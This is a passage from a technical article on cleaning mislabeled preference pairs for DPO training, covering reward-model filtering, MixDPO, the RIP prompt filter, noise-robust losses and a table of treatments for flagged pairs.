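| All five datasets after the reward check alone | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| All five datasets after the prompt-quality filter alone | 53.29 | 58.18 |
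| UltraMix recipe without the reward check | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Removing flagged pairs from TuluDPO raised the Llama average by about one point, more than the whole first version of UltraMix achieved. The same filtering raised the average for all five datasets on both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Leaving it out of the full recipe lowered the average by more than 3 points.

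Yet applying only the reward check to all five datasets together gave worse results than the unmodified TuluDPO. This is probably because code makes up a large share of the remaining pairs, since the code dataset is large and had the highest agreement rate. The reward check can improve a dataset that already has a good mix of data, but it can't determine how much of each kind to include.

A developer should compare each task category's share of the dataset before and after removal. If a category's share has fallen, the developer can regenerate pairs for its prompts, or remove the same percentage of pairs from every category, starting with the most negative margins. Training on a random subset of the same size as the cleaned dataset would also help, by showing how much of the gain comes from the choice of pairs. Neither Yeh and Li nor Djuhera and colleagues include this control.

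### The cost of losing close pairs

Removing the flagged pairs discards a larger share of the pairs whose responses are close in quality than of the clear ones. In the earlier dataset with 80% clear and 20% close pairs, the reward model flags 14% of the clear pairs and 48% of the close ones. Removing them all cuts the share of close pairs from 20% to 13%. Among the pairs that remain, the share of correct labels rises from 95% to 99% for clear pairs, but only from 60% to 69% for close ones.

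The flagged pairs may be the ones that matter. If the dataset is meant to teach a model to avoid subtle errors, a rejected response with one wrong dosage belongs in it, even though the reward model may score it almost the same as the preferred response.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, looked for another use for such pairs. They first split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the trained model did. They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one.

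Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only for pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5. On the others, the model learns to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}}=\begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_c,y_r) & \text{if the gap is at least } 0.5,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in $y_c$. DPO comes first, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and imitation follows on the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset. Pang and colleagues report better results than DPO on three benchmarks scored by LLM judges, above all on AlpacaEval 2 with its adjustment for length. They add that the imitation phase counteracts overly long answers, so part of the gain may come from brevity.

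Imitating the chosen response doesn't depend on the order of a close pair, but the response must be good. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to imitate its own answers, its scores fell. Removal is therefore safer for pairs made with small models. Constructed pairs have no ratings, so the reward margin would have to replace the rating gap, and the 0.5 threshold would not apply.

Keeping only pairs with wide reward margins can also make the trained model worse. When Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama on the 40% of pairs with the widest margins in HelpSteer3, a newer version of the HelpSteer data, its average score fell from 51.53 to 50.45. Keeping every pair with a positive margin raised it to 52.25.

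### Using the responses to find bad prompts

If many flagged pairs have bad prompts, it may be better to filter the prompts directly. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, reason that unclear prompts lead to poor and widely varying answers because the model has to guess what the user wants. They had Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of about 190,000 real user prompts 64 times, then used the highest-reward answer as the chosen response and the lowest-reward answer as the rejected one. Their filter, RIP, keeps a prompt only if the rejected response is long enough and its reward is high enough and not too far below that of the chosen response.

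Training on the remaining prompts gave a length-adjusted win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, 9.4 points higher than training on unfiltered prompts. The filter compares raw rewards across prompts. As discussed in earlier sections, this is a problem when judging responses, but the aim here is to judge prompts, so the part of the score that depends only on the prompt may even help.

RIP selects for small reward gaps, while Pang and colleagues got better results from large rating gaps. The two gaps measure different things. In RIP, the two responses are the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 answers from one model, so a small gap means the model answers the prompt consistently. In UltraFeedback, the responses usually come from different models, and a small gap means the judge rated them similarly.

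This also limits how RIP applies to constructed pairs. If a recipe asks for a harmful or mediocre answer, a low score for the rejected response shows that the recipe worked, and the prompt may be fine. A developer would need to sample several ordinary answers to each prompt and apply the filter to those. RIP can't detect wrongly ordered pairs either, because its reward model chose the order.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

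Instead of changing the data, a developer can change the loss. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)$ be the DPO loss on a pair as labeled and $\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)$ the loss with the labels swapped. Robust DPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

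where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels, which must be below one half.

To see why this works, take a pair in which response $A$ is better than response $B$. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaged over both cases, the terms with $\mathcal{L}(B,A)$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\mathcal{L}(A,B)=\mathcal{L}(A,B).$$

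On average, the loss therefore equals the one correct labels would have given. Plain DPO gives a pair with an implicit margin of −2 about seven times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2. The robust loss with $\varepsilon=0.15$ gives it only about three times the weight, so wrongly labeled pairs do less to reverse what the model has learned.

The cancellation requires every pair to have the same chance of a wrong label. When errors cluster in one kind of prompt, the correction can do harm. In the "candid" dataset, 11.5% of all labels are wrong, so a developer would set $\varepsilon=0.115$ and the loss would divide by 0.77. At the start of training, this raises the push on disputed questions from 90% to 117% of its strength with clean labels. On settled questions, where 70% of labels are wrong, it raises the push in the wrong direction from 40% to 52%.

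In PrefCleanBench, the robust loss scored below plain DPO on all four uncleaned datasets, for example 4.240 against 6.001 on HH-RLHF. Removing majority-flagged pairs before training raised its scores, but they stayed below those of plain DPO on the same cleaned data. Better settings might have helped, so these results don't show that the method is ineffective in general, but they give no reason to skip the cleaning.

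RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, replaces the single error rate with a weight for each pair. It alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be right and training the model with those estimates as weights. If the model's implicit margin for a pair is $m$, Bayes' rule gives

$$w=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.15$, a pair with $m=2$ gets a weight of 0.98 and a pair with $m=-2$ gets 0.43. This weighting handles scattered errors well, but on the settled questions it would down-weight the correctly labeled pairs, for the same reason that reward models trained on the dataset would flag them.

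An off-the-shelf reward model doesn't learn from the dataset's labels, so it could instead supply the probability that each label is right. In the dataset of 100,000 pairs, that probability would be 0.97 for an unflagged pair and 0.51 for a flagged one. Since 0.51 is barely better than chance, weighting a flagged pair properly has nearly the same effect as removing it.

### Choosing a treatment

Whether to remove, flip or keep a flagged pair depends on why the reward model flagged it, so the developer should read a sample from each category before applying one treatment to the whole category.

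| What the sample shows | Treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or unanswerable prompts, or two bad responses | Remove the prompt | The task mix changes |
| The rejected response came out as good as the chosen one | Regenerate it, with a limit on attempts | The reward model eventually accepts a bad pair by mistake |
| Two good responses, nearly tied | Remove the pair, or imitate the chosen response if it is better than what the model writes | Losing pairs that teach fine distinctions |
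| The rejected response is better, and a program or reader has confirmed it | Flip | The new chosen response may still be poor |
| Most labels in one category are wrong | Change the recipe for that category and regenerate | The new recipe needs its own check |
| The labels are right, but the reward model is biased or applies another standard | Keep | The reader may share the recipe's assumptions |
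| A mixture of right and wrong labels with no visible pattern | Remove, or keep under a robust loss if data is scarce | An unnoticed pattern in the errors |

If there is no time to read a sample, removal is the best default. It beat flipping in most of Yeh and Li's comparisons and improved every dataset in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments. Removal can still introduce bias, such as the shift toward longer chosen responses described earlier. Yeh and Li also warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

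### What to document

A label by construction looks the same in a data file as a label from a human reader. Someone who downloads the dataset can judge the labels only if its documentation includes:

- the recipe, with the models and prompts behind each response, and the standard by which the rejected response should be worse;
- the exact reward model, its length limit, and any known overlap between its training data and the dataset;
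- the agreement rate by category, and separately for pairs with a longer and a shorter chosen response;
- the number of pairs that people read, how they drew the sample, and the estimated error rate with its margin of error, for flagged and unflagged pairs;
- the number of pairs removed, flipped or regenerated in each category, and the task mix before and after.

Each pair's scores and the removed pairs are also worth publishing. Djuhera and colleagues released their annotated versions of all five datasets, with both reward scores for each pair, so other developers can apply a different cutoff or compare the flags with those of a newer reward model.
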